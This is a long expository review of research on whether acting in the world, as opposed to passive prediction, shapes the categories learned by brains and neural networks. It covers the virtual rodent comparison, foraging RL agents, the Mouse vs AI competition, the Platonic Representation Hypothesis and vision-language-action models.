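Peelen, Bracci and colleagues (2013), in *Tool Selectivity in Left Occipitotemporal Cortex Develops Without Vision*, studied people born blind to test whether a nearby region that responds to pictures of tools needs visual experience to develop. They used words instead of pictures and found that the region's selectivity for tools develops without visual experience. The table compares the groups.

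| Group | Has used tools by hand | Has seen others use them | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with hands | yes | yes | present |
| People born without hands | no | yes | overlap of hands and tools in four of five |
| People born blind | yes | no | response to tools present |
| People with neither experience | no | no | unknown |

In Medical Xpress' *Getting a handle on brain organization* (2017), Striem-Amit said of this combination that if people don't need sensory and motor experience for the response, they may not need any experience at all. That doesn't follow from the first three rows. Using tools and watching others use them might each be enough to produce the response, so people who lack one could still develop it through the other.

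She also mentioned that researchers could learn more by studying the families of people born without hands. A husband or wife may have watched their spouse use tools with their feet for years without ever doing it themselves. If the watching spouse's visual cortex groups feet with tools more than usual, watching is enough to form at least this kind of category. If it doesn't, that would weaken the explanation from watching, although the spouse might also have started watching too late in life for it to have this effect.

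A person's own actions do affect other parts of the brain. *Plasticity based on compensatory effector use* (Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2018) reports that in people born without hands, the association areas for sensation and movement reorganise around the body parts used instead, but the primary areas do not. *How the Brain Constructs Human Tool-Using Abilities* (Teber) describes a later study, which found that the motor system groups tool-use actions by type across body parts, even in people born without hands. Actions performed with different body parts can therefore still belong to one category.

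The visual cortex seems to change less. According to *Artificial limb representation in amputees*, losing a hand leaves the visual representation of hands unchanged. Amputees who used an artificial limb more had stronger connections between the visual and sensorimotor hand areas, but the comparison can't show whether the greater use came before the stronger connections.

*Expert Tool Users Show Increased Differentiation between Visual Representations* reports that the visual cortex of people with long experience of using a litter picker, a stick with a gripping claw, represented hands and tools as more distinct than other people's did. This contradicts the expectation that practice makes a tool more like a hand. People who often work with both may have more need to tell them apart. But experts have also seen the tool far more often than other people, so exposure alone could explain the difference.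 Zhong's group solved this problem in mice by adding unrewarded exposure.

Inherited preferences that reflect ancestors' needs can also influence which categories an infant learns, without supplying the categories themselves. Byrnes suggests that simple circuits in the brainstem, which develop without learning, draw an infant's attention to faces and human voices, among other things. He would bet that infants attend more to speech than to birdsong even after hearing equal amounts of both, though he says he has not reviewed the evidence in depth. An infant with this preference would take in more speech than birdsong from the same surroundings, and could then learn the categories of speech from the statistics of what it hears.

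## Networks trained to act and networks trained to predict, given the same images

Zhong's unrewarded mice still ran to move down the corridor, and no experimenter can raise a mouse that sees a normal world without ever acting in it. With neural networks, researchers can come much closer to separating seeing from acting. They can record what one network sees while it controls a body, then use the recording to train copies that control nothing. Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021) did this with a simulated animal called the virtual rodent in *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*.

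### The rodent and its passive copies

In 2020, Josh Merel and colleagues introduced a virtual rodent with a realistic body in a physics simulator. They used reinforcement learning to train it on four tasks: climbing out of an uneven bowl, running and jumping over gaps, searching a maze for orbs, and tapping an orb twice with a set time between the taps. A visual network turns each 64-by-64-pixel image from the rodent's viewpoint into the activity of 128 units. Other networks combine this activity with signals about the body's own position, keep a memory of recent events, and produce 38 numbers that move the body. No input identifies the current task, so the rodent has to infer it from what it sees.

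Lindsay's group trained new networks with the same architecture as the trained rodent's visual network, using images the rodent had recorded. Some learned without labels. An autoencoder compressed and reconstructed each image, a variational autoencoder did the same but added randomness to the compressed code, and a contrastive network was trained to detect whether two images came from consecutive moments. Others learned to predict labels from the recording, which were the current task, the reward that followed an image, the orientation of the body, or all three. The researchers trained three copies of each kind from different random starting weights and also tested untrained networks.

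The passive networks learned from the rodent's recordings, so the comparison largely removes the effect of choosing what to look at. The images don't match exactly, because the rodent also saw what it came across while it was still clumsy. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the rodent's goals and its body sense, because its visual network learned as part of a system that had both.

### Similarity from the first layer to the last

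The researchers showed every network the same 2,048 test images, 512 from each task, and recorded activity at four depths. For each pair of images they calculated

d = 1 − corr(rᵢ, rⱼ),

where rᵢ is the list of activity levels for image i. Identical patterns give 0, unrelated patterns give 1, and opposed patterns give more than 1. They then used RSA to check whether different networks found the same pairs of images similar.

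Many of the correlations between networks were close to 1 in the first of the four layers, but many were close to 0 in the last. Copies trained on the same objective from different random starting weights stayed similar, so the starting weights can't explain the divergence. On average, the network trained by reinforcement learning (the RL network) was the least like the others, most clearly in the first three layers.

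The networks' shared architecture, rather than learning, probably accounts for a good part of their agreement in early layers, because untrained networks also resembled the trained ones fairly closely. The agreement may therefore be weaker evidence for the sensory-statistics view than it seems.

Passive networks with different objectives also differed from one another in the last layer, so the disagreement there is not specific to acting. Some of the RL network's best matches were passive networks trained to identify the current task, from which Lindsay and colleagues infer that the rodent had learned to recognise its task by sight. Grouping images by task is natural for an agent that needs different behaviour in each task, but the input also favours this grouping, since a simple classifier could identify the task quite well even from the activity of an untrained network.

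### A sparser code with more components

The RL network also differed in how it used its units. In Olshausen and Field's sparse code, each image made only a few elements active. Lindsay's group measured a related property, how selectively each unit responds across images:

s = [1 − (Σr)² / (n Σr²)] / (1 − 1/n).

Here r is the unit's response to an image and n is the number of images. With four images, a unit scores 0 if it responds equally to all of them, 0.67 if it responds equally to two and not to the others, and 1 if it responds to only one. Units in the RL network were more selective than those in the other networks, especially in the last two layers. In the RL network, most pairs of images produced unrelated or opposed patterns of activity from the second layer on.

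The researchers then counted how many independent patterns of variation, or principal components, they needed to account for 85% of the variance in each network's last layer. If the components have variances of 6, 3 and 1, for example, the first two account for 90% of the total, so two are enough. The table gives this count, averaged over three copies of every network except the RL network.

| Training objective | Components for 85% of the variance |
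|---|---|
| Predict the reward | 1.33 |
| Report the body's orientation | 3.67 |
| Identify the task | 4.33 |
| Judge whether images are consecutive (contrastive) | 5.33 |
| All three labels | 7 |
| Reconstruct the image (variational autoencoder) | 8 |
| Reconstruct the image (autoencoder) | 10.67 |
| Earn reward in four tasks (RL) | 22 |

The networks trained on labels had 1, 3, 4 and 8 outputs respectively, and each has about as many components as outputs. They seem to have retained roughly the information their objectives required. If so, controlling the rodent's body in four environments requires the visual network to represent much more.

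The example of the forager with two categories would lead us to expect the opposite, since that forager needed less information than a learner trained to reconstruct its input. But the rodent has more to do than accept or refuse food, and the autoencoder's error depends heavily on large areas of colour, which a few components can describe. The count also measures how evenly a network spreads its activity, and a distinction that accounts for little of the variance barely changes the count.

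The reward-predicting networks received the rodent's rewards as labels and ended up with the simplest code of all, so information about reward, without the goal of earning it, is not enough to produce the RL network's code. However, these networks only had to predict the next reward from a single image, while the rodent learned to earn rewards many steps ahead.

There are two reasons to doubt that training to act created the 22 components. First, untrained networks also had many components in the last layer, so RL training may have preserved variety that the other objectives removed. Second, Lindsay's group got the RL network already trained from the rodent's makers but trained the comparison networks themselves, with a penalty on large weights. Differences in training settings could therefore explain part of the gap.

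### Copying the rodent's movements

Another possible explanation is that the rodent's visual network needs many components because the rodent's body needs 38 commands. Lindsay's group tested this by training networks to reproduce the recorded commands (behaviour cloning). A network given only images did very badly. A network also given the rodent's body sense explained about 40% of the variation in the commands (r² of about 0.4), but it had learned to reduce the activity of its visual part to zero and did just as well with blank images.

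The current position of the limbs predicts their next movement well, and a single image of a maze adds nothing useful. The rodent still needs vision to do its tasks. Lindsay and colleagues conclude that it uses vision to recognise goals and plan over longer periods, with the help of its memory.

So producing the same movements doesn't require the same visual categories, or any visual categories. But the copying network had no memory and only had to predict one step at a time. A network that had to reproduce a whole run through the maze might well have used the images.

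### When a different geometry means different categories

A sparser code with more components can still have the same categories. Suppose two networks see two images of the maze and two of the bowl, with these invented dissimilarities:

| Pair | Contrastive network | RL network |
|---|---|---|
| Both maze images | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Both bowl images | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| One of each (four pairs) | 0.80 to 0.83 | 1.01 to 1.04 |

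If the four mixed pairs are also in the same order, the rank correlation is 1 and every image has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. The only difference is that the RL network places the images farther apart. Sparseness and the number of components are therefore poor evidence about categories.

The low RSA scores are better evidence, because they mean the networks ranked pairs of images differently. But when nearly all dissimilarities are close to 1, small changes can reorder them. Raising the dissimilarity between the two maze images by 0.10 would change them from the most similar pair in the RL network to the least similar. In the contrastive network, they would still be far more similar than any mixed pair.

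In a test that bears more directly on categories, Lindsay's group trained simple classifiers to read the task, the reward and the body's orientation from each network's last layer. The classifiers read the task well from the RL network, and the reward and orientation fairly well. They read all three fairly well from the variational autoencoder and the contrastive network. These two passive networks therefore kept much of the information that matters to the rodent, though they arranged it differently from the RL network.

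The experiment is still the most direct comparison of acting and predicting described so far, and it shows convincingly that the training objective affects which images a network represents as similar. It is much weaker evidence that acting has an effect of its own, particularly because it includes only one RL network. The passive copies varied little, but a second rodent trained with RL might have learned to represent the images differently.

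### Agents that only have to survive

An agent's behaviour can reveal its categories without comparing internal states. Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024), in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents whose only goal was to stay fed. Each agent moved through a simulated field with ten kinds of food, five nourishing and five harmful. Its satiety ranged from 0 to 100 and fell steadily, and the agent died at 0. Its reward at every moment was its current satiety. The foods changed satiety by −25 to +50 points, and the researchers varied their appearance.

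When all the nourishing foods were red apples and all the harmful ones blue, the agents ate red apples and avoided blue ones, but they could not pick out the most nourishing red apples, which looked the same as the others. When the researchers used eight striped patterns for the ten foods, the agents tended to be most drawn to the most nourishing foods and most averse to the most harmful ones. An agent's goals can therefore lead it to use a distinction, but only if that distinction is present in the input.

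In the hardest version, each kind of food was a class of photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, so two items of the same food could look very different. An agent choosing at random would have picked up each kind equally often. Agents without memory could barely tell good food from bad, while agents with memory did better and lived longer.

Without class labels, the better agents learned from the consequences of eating photographs to treat varied ones in the same class alike. This is good evidence that reward can teach visual categories, but it does not show that these categories differ from those a passive learner would form, because photographs in one class also tend to share shapes and colours. A sharper test would make half the photographs in each class nourishing and half harmful, depending on an inconspicuous detail, and train a predictive network on the same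 scenes.

The agents' internal estimates of future reward also depended on their architecture. If an agent could sense its satiety, or had a memory from which to work it out, its estimate depended partly on how hungry it was. Agents with neither couldn't learn that the same apple is worth more when they are hungry, so their estimates depended mainly on how soon they would next eat. Agents with the same goals and surroundings therefore grouped situations differently.

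### Acting networks as models of visual cortex

If acting shapes the visual cortex, networks trained to act should predict its responses better than passive networks do. Lindsay and colleagues compared their networks with recordings from five visual areas of mice that had viewed natural scenes. The RL network, the contrastive networks and the reward-predicting networks matched the recordings best. One layer of the RL network had the highest average score in all five areas, but some individual contrastive networks beat it. Given that there was one RL network and three contrastive ones, this result is close to a tie. It fits Zhong's finding that most learning in mouse visual cortex doesn't need reward.

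In monkeys, the result depended on the visual area. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Predict Visual Responses in the Brain*, Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues (2021) trained six networks to do different tasks in the shooting game Doom and two to classify pictures, all with nearly the same architecture. They then used each network's activity to predict the responses of neurons in four areas of the macaque ventral stream, the pathway for recognising objects.

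In V1 and V2, the two earliest visual areas, two of the six game-players did about as well as the better classifier. In the later areas, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, both classifiers did better than every game-player. This is some evidence against the idea that embodied learning explains object recognition, because object categories are clearest in the inferotemporal cortex.

But the networks were trained on different images. The game-players had seen only Doom's crude graphics, while the better classifier had learned from photographs of objects and textures that the researchers chose to resemble the test images. They meant this classifier as an upper limit. The other classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, predicted V1 and V2 worse than an untrained network did. Training images evidently made a large difference, as Conwell and colleagues found with a much larger set of networks.

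The six game-playing networks can be compared more fairly with each other, since their game worlds looked alike. A network trained on a complex shooting task predicted activity in V1 and the inferotemporal cortex much better than one trained on a simple shooting task. The task may have changed what the network had to distinguish, but it may also have changed the images it received, because each network played its own game.

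### Networks that estimate their own movement

The dorsal stream, which handles motion and spatial relations, looks like a better place to find effects of action. In *Your head is there to move you around*, Mineault, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2021) proposed that dorsal stream neurons have their properties because an animal must track its own movement. They trained a network to estimate how a viewer was moving from short videos shot from the viewer's perspective. The network has no goals and controls nothing, but the correct answers used in training give it information about movement that isn't explicit in the video. An animal could get similar information from its balance organs and eye-movement commands.

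The network trained with labels developed units like those in the dorsal stream. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), a thesis, reports that this network predicted a set of recorded neurons better than any earlier model. A second model in the thesis learned to recover the viewer's movement from images without labels, and it predicted the same neurons much better. The two models also differed in architecture and training data, so the lack of labels may not explain the improvement, but the result shows that a network can learn to recover the viewer's movement without them.

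*3D View Prediction Models of the Dorsal Visual Stream* (2023) also favours prediction. Its network learned to predict how a scene would look from a new camera position. This network was typically better than networks trained on flat images at predicting activity in high-level parietal areas, which belong to the dorsal stream. The flat-image networks were typically better for high-level areas of the ventral stream. Predicting how a scene looks from a different position is useful for moving through it, but the network did not have to navigate.

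*STSBench* (Trepka, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of recordings, from 2,244 neurons in motion-sensitive areas of two macaques that watched about 4,500 short clips of first-person video. Networks trained directly on the neurons' responses predicted new responses better than Mineault's network did, though they had the advantage of being trained on the same neurons they were tested on. The result shows that the self-motion account leaves some of the activity in these areas unexplained, but it doesn't show which training objective would explain the rest.

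The monkeys in this experiment had to keep their eyes on a fixed spot while they watched scenes filmed by people. Their neurons may respond differently when the motion comes from the monkeys' own walking or looking around, as neurons in Attinger's mice did.

### Mice and agents in the same game

*Mouse vs. AI*, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, avoided this problem by recording from animals while they acted (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025). Mice ran on a floating ball to move through a virtual landscape with trees, grass and moving shadows. They had five seconds to reach a grey object about as bright as its surroundings. They learned the task in about 13 sessions, and expert mice usually succeeded in more than 70% of trials. Competitors used reinforcement learning to train networks on the same task from grey images of 86 by 155 pixels.

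One part of the competition tested whether the networks could still find the object in fog and other difficult conditions. The other tested whether they had learned to represent the scene as the mice did. The organisers showed each trained network the video the mice had seen and used the network's activity to predict the activity of the mice's neurons. According to the competition's website, Mouse vs AI, they reduced each layer's activity to 50 components so that larger networks would have no advantage. Each network's score was the average correlation between predicted and actual neural activity for its best layer. The final test included more than 50,000 neurons.

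The rules required every competitor to train only on the task, not on the neural data, and to reach the object in more than half of a set of trials. This is a good way to find out whether learning to forage can produce activity like a mouse's. But the competition included no purely predictive networks, so its ranking can't confirm or contradict the finding by Lindsay's group that the RL network differed from the others.

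The winners' results also suggest that differences in training had little effect on the score. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several versions of a large network with 17.8 million adjustable weights, and for a small one with 1.4 million. The table shows some of these results.

| Network | Training steps | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 60,000 | 0.1467 |
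| Large | 80,000 | 0.1495 |
| Large | 200,000 (two versions) | 0.1507 and 0.1470 |
| Large | 520,000 | 0.1470 |
| Large | 1,140,000 | 0.1517 |
| Small | 500,000 | 0.1451 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that a network must be large and deep to match the visual cortex, while a simple one performs better in fog. The second conclusion has solid support, since a small network scored 95.4% on the robustness test and a 24-layer network only 66%. The first has much less support, because the two large networks trained for about 200,000 steps differ by 0.0037 in their match to the cortex, more than twice the gap between the small network and the weakest large one.

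The winning network reached 97% of its final score after 60,000 steps, about a twentieth of its longest training run. It may have learned the relevant features very early, or most of the score may come from the architecture and from simple properties of the video, such as overall brightness. In the second case, an untrained network would score nearly as well. Pham and colleagues report no results for an untrained network, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The second is plausible because Nils Leutengger's preprint of April 2026, listed on MIT's *brain score* page, reports that untrained convolutional networks match trained ones in comparisons with human V1.

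All the scores are also low. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activity. Much of the rest is probably noise or related to the mouse's movements, so even an excellent visual model would score far below 1.

Like one of the methods in Conwell's comparison, the scoring fits new weights to the neurons, so it may miss differences in how networks group what they see. According to one abstract in *Contributed Talk Sessions* (2025), from the computational neuroscience conference CCN, scores of this kind agree only moderately with how networks behave. In another, Itamar Avitan and Tal Golan report that the method can fail to identify the network that produced the responses.

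The competition's materials could support a much better test. A researcher could train one copy of a visual network by reinforcement learning in the virtual landscape, train a second to predict the next frame in the first copy's recordings, train a third to predict both the next frame and the rewards, and leave a fourth untrained. Comparing several runs of each using RSA and nearest-neighbour alignment could then show whether acting changes which scenes the network represents as similar, and whether the mice group them the same way.

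## How far passive predictive models and acting agents should converge

The virtual rodent's visual network processed small images and was used for only four tasks. Differences between networks of that size might shrink in systems that learn from far more data and for far more purposes, as some researchers expect. If they are right, whether a large model learned by predicting or by acting should affect its categories less and less.

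### A shared statistical model of reality

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event, and a network that learns enough from either will come to represent the event.

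Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks by nearest-neighbour alignment. Networks that did well on many visual tasks were more closely aligned with each other than weak networks were. The researchers then gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it aligned with the vision models on which items were alike, even though it had learned only from text.

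Agreement between the vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. If each item has ten neighbours, this means the two models share 1.6 of them on average. With about a thousand items, unrelated models would share about 0.1, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

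Chance agreement is a bigger problem for measures that use the whole layout of the items. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that such scores rise when a network has more units, even if the two networks are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks higher scores.

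Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and recalculates the score many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if the score is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.50 falls to 0.17 if τ is 0.40. After this correction, one common whole-layout measure no longer rose systematically with model size. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour alignment, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

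The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that better models increasingly agree on which things are most alike, but not on how far apart things are. This claim is still relevant because the predictors' and the forager's categories in the earlier mushroom example differed in their nearest neighbours.

Agreement on neighbours also doesn't show what a network's states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If an internal state occurs for cows and also for horses on dark nights, it might represent cows, sometimes wrongly, or correctly represent "cow or horse in the dark". Correlations between two networks can't distinguish these cases, because both networks might respond to the horses. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to take into account how a system uses its representations in tasks.

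### Many tasks, large models and simple solutions

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. One is that the more tasks a representation must support, the fewer representations are good enough. For example, the four items in the foraging example can be sorted into categories in 15 ways, including putting them all in one category and giving each its own. Only four of the 15 keep edible items apart from poisonous ones. If the forager must also put each item on the right shelf, the only way left is to give each item its own category.

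Another reason is capacity. A small model may be unable to form the best representation for its objective, and two small models may fall short in different ways. Larger models can come closer to the best representations for their objectives, and so to each other, provided those representations are similar.

But capacity and many tasks don't fully determine how an agent arranges items internally. Two agents can keep all four items apart and still disagree about which are neighbours, as agents A and B did when they used the same four internal numbers in a different order. Huh and colleagues' remaining argument is that deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly, so they should avoid needlessly complicated arrangements. They might plausibly avoid agent B's order, which has no basis in the items' appearance. However, that order puts edible items next to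 each other, which might be simpler for an agent that mostly eats.

Huh and colleagues also say that their argument for the hypothesis holds only for systems that must do well at many tasks, and that a specialised system may use shortcuts that have little to do with reality. In a mild example from their own results, CLIP, a vision model that learns from captions, matched language models less closely after further training to classify images into a fixed set of classes.

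Two models also cannot converge if they have fundamentally different information. For example, a caption leaves out some of what a person experiences when seeing a solar eclipse, and a picture cannot convey a belief in free speech. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision models. Huh and colleagues also note that robotics has not shown the same convergence, partly because slow and expensive hardware limits the amount and variety of data.

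### What a contrastive learner converges on

Huh and colleagues also work out where a contrastive learner would end up in an idealised world. Apart from a constant, its best representation gives observations a and b a similarity of

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the share of nearby pairs (observations close together in time) that consist of a and b, and P(a) and P(b) are the shares of each observation alone. Things are similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict. If pictures and captions both record every event completely, they have the same probabilities and lead to the same similarities.

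*Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence for convergence but objects to the philosophical interpretation, because this endpoint is a statistic of the process that generated the data, and that process usually includes somebody's behaviour. Suppose cups and saucers each make up 10% of what one person looks at, and 5% of nearby pairs are a cup and a saucer. Their similarity is log(0.05/(0.1 × 0.1)), or 1.61. Someone else looks at cups and saucers just as often but keeps the cups on a separate shelf, so only 1% of nearby pairs are a cup and a saucer. The similarity is then log 1, or 0, which is also correct for that person's data.

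The same formula can also make a passive learner sensitive to consequences. If a recording includes the stomach aches that followed some of a forager's meals, aches will often accompany the poisonous mushrooms but not the edible ones. That difference gives the learner a reason to separate the two kinds, even though it has no goal of its own.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a related idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. He suggests that for most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly everything that matters far away from the system. For example, the air in a tyre contains a vast number of molecules, but someone who wants to know how the car will handle needs only the pressure and perhaps the temperature. He also suggests that people's everyday concepts are largely such summaries, and that many different kinds of mind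 would learn roughly the same ones.

Wentworth and David Lorell later gave conditions under which learners have to agree. Suppose a fixed share of the mushrooms in a wood is poisonous, and each mushroom is poisonous or not independently of the others. Once a learner knows the share, it can't predict the next mushroom any better by examining another one. A learner can also estimate the share from any large enough sample. If the true share is 30%, the standard error for a sample of 400 mushrooms is 2.3 percentage points, so two foragers in different parts of the wood will reach nearly the same figure.

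Any other summary that makes the two halves of the wood independent must also contain the share. The share can be worked out from either half, so if the summary did not determine it, examining one half would still help to predict the other, and the halves would not be independent.

This is a good reason to expect different predictors to have something in common, whatever their architecture. It applies to an agent only if the agent needs such a summary. A forager deciding where to search tomorrow benefits from knowing the share in each wood. The forager with four items gets a random item each time, so nothing about one item matters for the next, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect this forager to agree with a predictor.

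Another objection is that the observed agreement between models may come partly from human choices about what to record. The LessWrong essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* argues that current AI systems are converging on the statistics of a human-scale world, filtered through human instruments and theories. People choose what to photograph and what to say about it, so models trained on photographs and models trained on captions both learn from what people find worth recording.

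### What selection, signal and goals predict

If action shapes categories only by selecting the input, a passive model should agree more with an agent as its data covers more of what the agent encounters, even if that data doesn't include the agent's own recordings. But the proportions of the data also matter, as the cups and saucers show, so two agents with very different habits could agree less with each other than each does with a passive model trained on that agent's recordings.

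If action matters as a signal, more recordings of the same kind won't always narrow the gap between passive models and acting agents, as with the colour cycles and the lever. The gap should shrink sharply once the recordings include enough varied actions, and further actions should then add little. V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 fit this prediction, since both needed only modest amounts of action data.

The goal route predicts that agreement between the predictor and the agent depends on how many different goals the agent has and how much capacity both have. An agent with more varied goals needs more of the predictor's distinctions and, by the theorem on general agents, more knowledge of how the environment works.

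This agreement may be one-sided. A large enough predictor will probably represent the distinctions an agent needs, because they help to predict something, but the agent can do without much of the predictor's detail. A simple classifier might be able to read the agent's categories from the predictor's internal states, but not the predictor's categories from the agent's states. Nearest-neighbour alignment could still be low, because it depends on which differences contribute most to the distances between internal states.

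### World models with different visual encoders

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning the same dynamics makes different models agree. Each model had a visual encoder that turned images into lists of features, and a predictor that used past features and actions to predict the next features. The researchers froze the encoders and trained only the predictors, which all had the same six-layer design.

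The encoders came from four families. Three were transformers: DINOv2, trained on unlabelled images; SigLIP, trained to match images to text; and MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The fourth, ResNet, was a convolutional network. The simulated environments included a maze, a wall with an opening, objects to push, a rope and a pile of small particles.

Li and colleagues used the predictor with the smallest DINOv2 encoder as their reference because it planned well in most environments. Over ten passes through the training data, agreement with the reference increased in most environments for predictors with SigLIP and MAE encoders. Predictors with larger DINOv2 encoders agreed with it from early on, while the ResNet model's agreement stayed low.

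The similarities between the predictors could simply have come from their encoders. To check this, Li and colleagues compared the encoders with each other, then compared the predictors after one and ten passes through the data. Agreement between the encoders was already well above zero, but it was usually lower in the predictors after one pass. By the tenth pass it had often risen again, especially among the transformers. The predictors didn't generally become more like their own encoders over the same period, so at least some of the later agreement seems to be new.

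The trend did not always continue when the researchers extended training to around 50 passes. Agreement sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed level. This suggests that shared dynamics can make models more alike for a while, but if the models were all still approaching one final representation, we would expect agreement to keep rising.

The ResNet model's failure to converge is hard to interpret. It planned poorly in most environments, so it may have differed from the stronger models only because it was weak. But in the maze it succeeded in 76% of attempts, slightly more than the models with larger DINOv2 encoders, and still agreed less with the reference than they did. A convolutional encoder may therefore have a lasting effect on the predictor. ResNet also differed from the other encoders in training and size, however, and either difference could explain the result.

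In another test, Li and colleagues joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. They trained only small adapter networks to translate between the two parts, then used the combined model for planning. The table shows how often it reached the goal.

| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
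| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

On their own, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models reached the goal in 90% and 86% of attempts in the wall environment. Combining them therefore lowered the success rate, but the result was still useful. With MAE layers at the front, the combined models almost always failed in the wall environment but did well in the maze. The maze may be easy enough that a rough translation is enough. A comparison with untrained front layers would help show how much of the success came from the adapters.

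The models in this study differed in their vision, but all received actions as input and had the same objective, and none learned from reward. The study therefore supports convergence among predictors that have the same signal, but it does not test the effect of having a goal.

### Matching what a robot sees to how it moves

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot controller made by further training such a model to output movements. In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked whether better controllers represent two scenes as similar when the scenes call for similar movements. Similarity of this kind would resemble the bisimulation distance, which also ignores appearance and compares consequences.

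They used thousands of recorded episodes of people steering robot arms. For each episode, they gave the model one image and the written instruction, and averaged its internal states into one list of numbers. They also compared the recorded paths of the robot's hand over the following steps, including its rotation and grip, and allowed for differences in speed. For each episode, they then found the ten nearest neighbours by the model's internal states and the ten nearest by movement. Their score measures how much these two sets overlap, with extra weight for neighbours that the model represents as more similar.

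Suppose a robot must lift a cup in a bright kitchen, lift a similar cup in a dark office, and open a drawer in the same kitchen. A model scores well if it groups the two cup-lifting scenes by their similar movement, and badly if it groups the two kitchen scenes by their similar appearance.

Across 12 VLAs, the score correlated at 0.717 with success on a simulated set of tasks. The uncertainty is large because there were so few models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.91. The correlation was positive for every length of movement tested, ranging from 0.61 to 0.717 on the main set of recordings. The scores were low, between 0.017 and 0.036 at the length with the highest correlation, which means that even in the most successful controllers, few episodes that the model represented similarly were also close in movement.

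Xie and colleagues also measured eight vision-language models before any robot training. The score correlated at 0.681 with the success of the controllers that other researchers later built from these models, all by the same recipe. Scores on answering questions about images correlated at −0.154 with that success. This suggests that some models acquire an arrangement useful for movement from passive training alone, and that ordinary tests of visual understanding do not detect it. But the first correlation would have a p-value of about 0.06 in a two-sided test, so the result needs repeating with more models.

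The largest effect came from freezing the vision encoder during training. This lowered the alignment score by 41% and the success rate by 40%, compared with a controller of the same design whose encoder could change. Xie and colleagues conclude that training the whole model improves performance by bringing its internal states closer to the structure of movement.

The paper reports alignment scores of 0.0188 for the original vision-language model, 0.0245 for the fully trained controller, and 0.0144 for the controller with the frozen encoder. Robot training with a frozen encoder therefore seems to have reduced alignment, rather than just preventing an improvement. Perhaps the later layers lost some of their earlier organisation while adapting to images that the encoder could not be adjusted to represent.

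Xie and colleagues also tested whether the robot's body matters. For three models that control two-armed robots, the score's correlation with success was 0.999 with recordings of a two-armed robot and 0.246 with recordings of a one-armed robot. But three models have only six possible orders, so even a meaningless score would rank them correctly one time in six. The two sets of recordings also differed in more than the number of arms. In the comparison with 12 controllers, recordings from two different one-armed robots gave nearly the same correlation, so the finer details of the body made little difference.

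In an appendix, Xie and colleagues applied their score to 14 frozen vision encoders that others had used to train controllers. When controllers learned by copying very few demonstrations, the correlation between the score and their success was 0.677. It fell to 0.236 with the largest number of demonstrations. There was no positive correlation when controllers learned by reinforcement learning from the task's own rewards, although success in those experiments varied so much between runs that it was a poor measure of the encoders. The score may therefore measure how easy it is to learn movements from a representation when data is scarce, but it doesn't show that every capable agent must converge on that arrangement.

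This study compares controllers with recorded paths of a robot's hand. Each controller began as a passive model and then learned mainly to copy people's actions. Like the study on world models, it doesn't directly compare a passive model with an agent that learned independently by reinforcement learning. The virtual rodent comes closer to that comparison, but it is one small network.

### Watching an action and carrying it out

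*Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two separately trained models, one that recognised actions in video and one that controlled a simulated robot arm. The title refers to neurons, first found in macaques, that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it.

Zhu and colleagues froze both models and trained two linear maps to bring their internal states into a common space. When they took an action from one model and looked for its closest match in the other, the match was correct more than 60% of the time, and more often for actions that the models had recognised or performed successfully. When they trained the two models together and rewarded agreement between them, accuracy at recognising actions rose from 71.6% to 74.9%.

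The result is weaker evidence for convergence than it first appears. The maps were trained on examples of matching states, whereas Huh and colleagues compared their models without such training. The paired actions also shared a written instruction. The controller received that instruction as input, and the video model had learned to match videos with text, so the maps might have linked the models through the instruction rather than through a shared representation of movement. Finally, the controller learned from demonstrations, without a reward that could have given it different categories.

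### What robot training does to object categories

If training for action moves a model's internal states closer to the structure of movement, it may also move them away from categories the robot doesn't use. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) looks for such losses in OpenVLA, a robot controller, by comparing it with the vision-language model it was built from.

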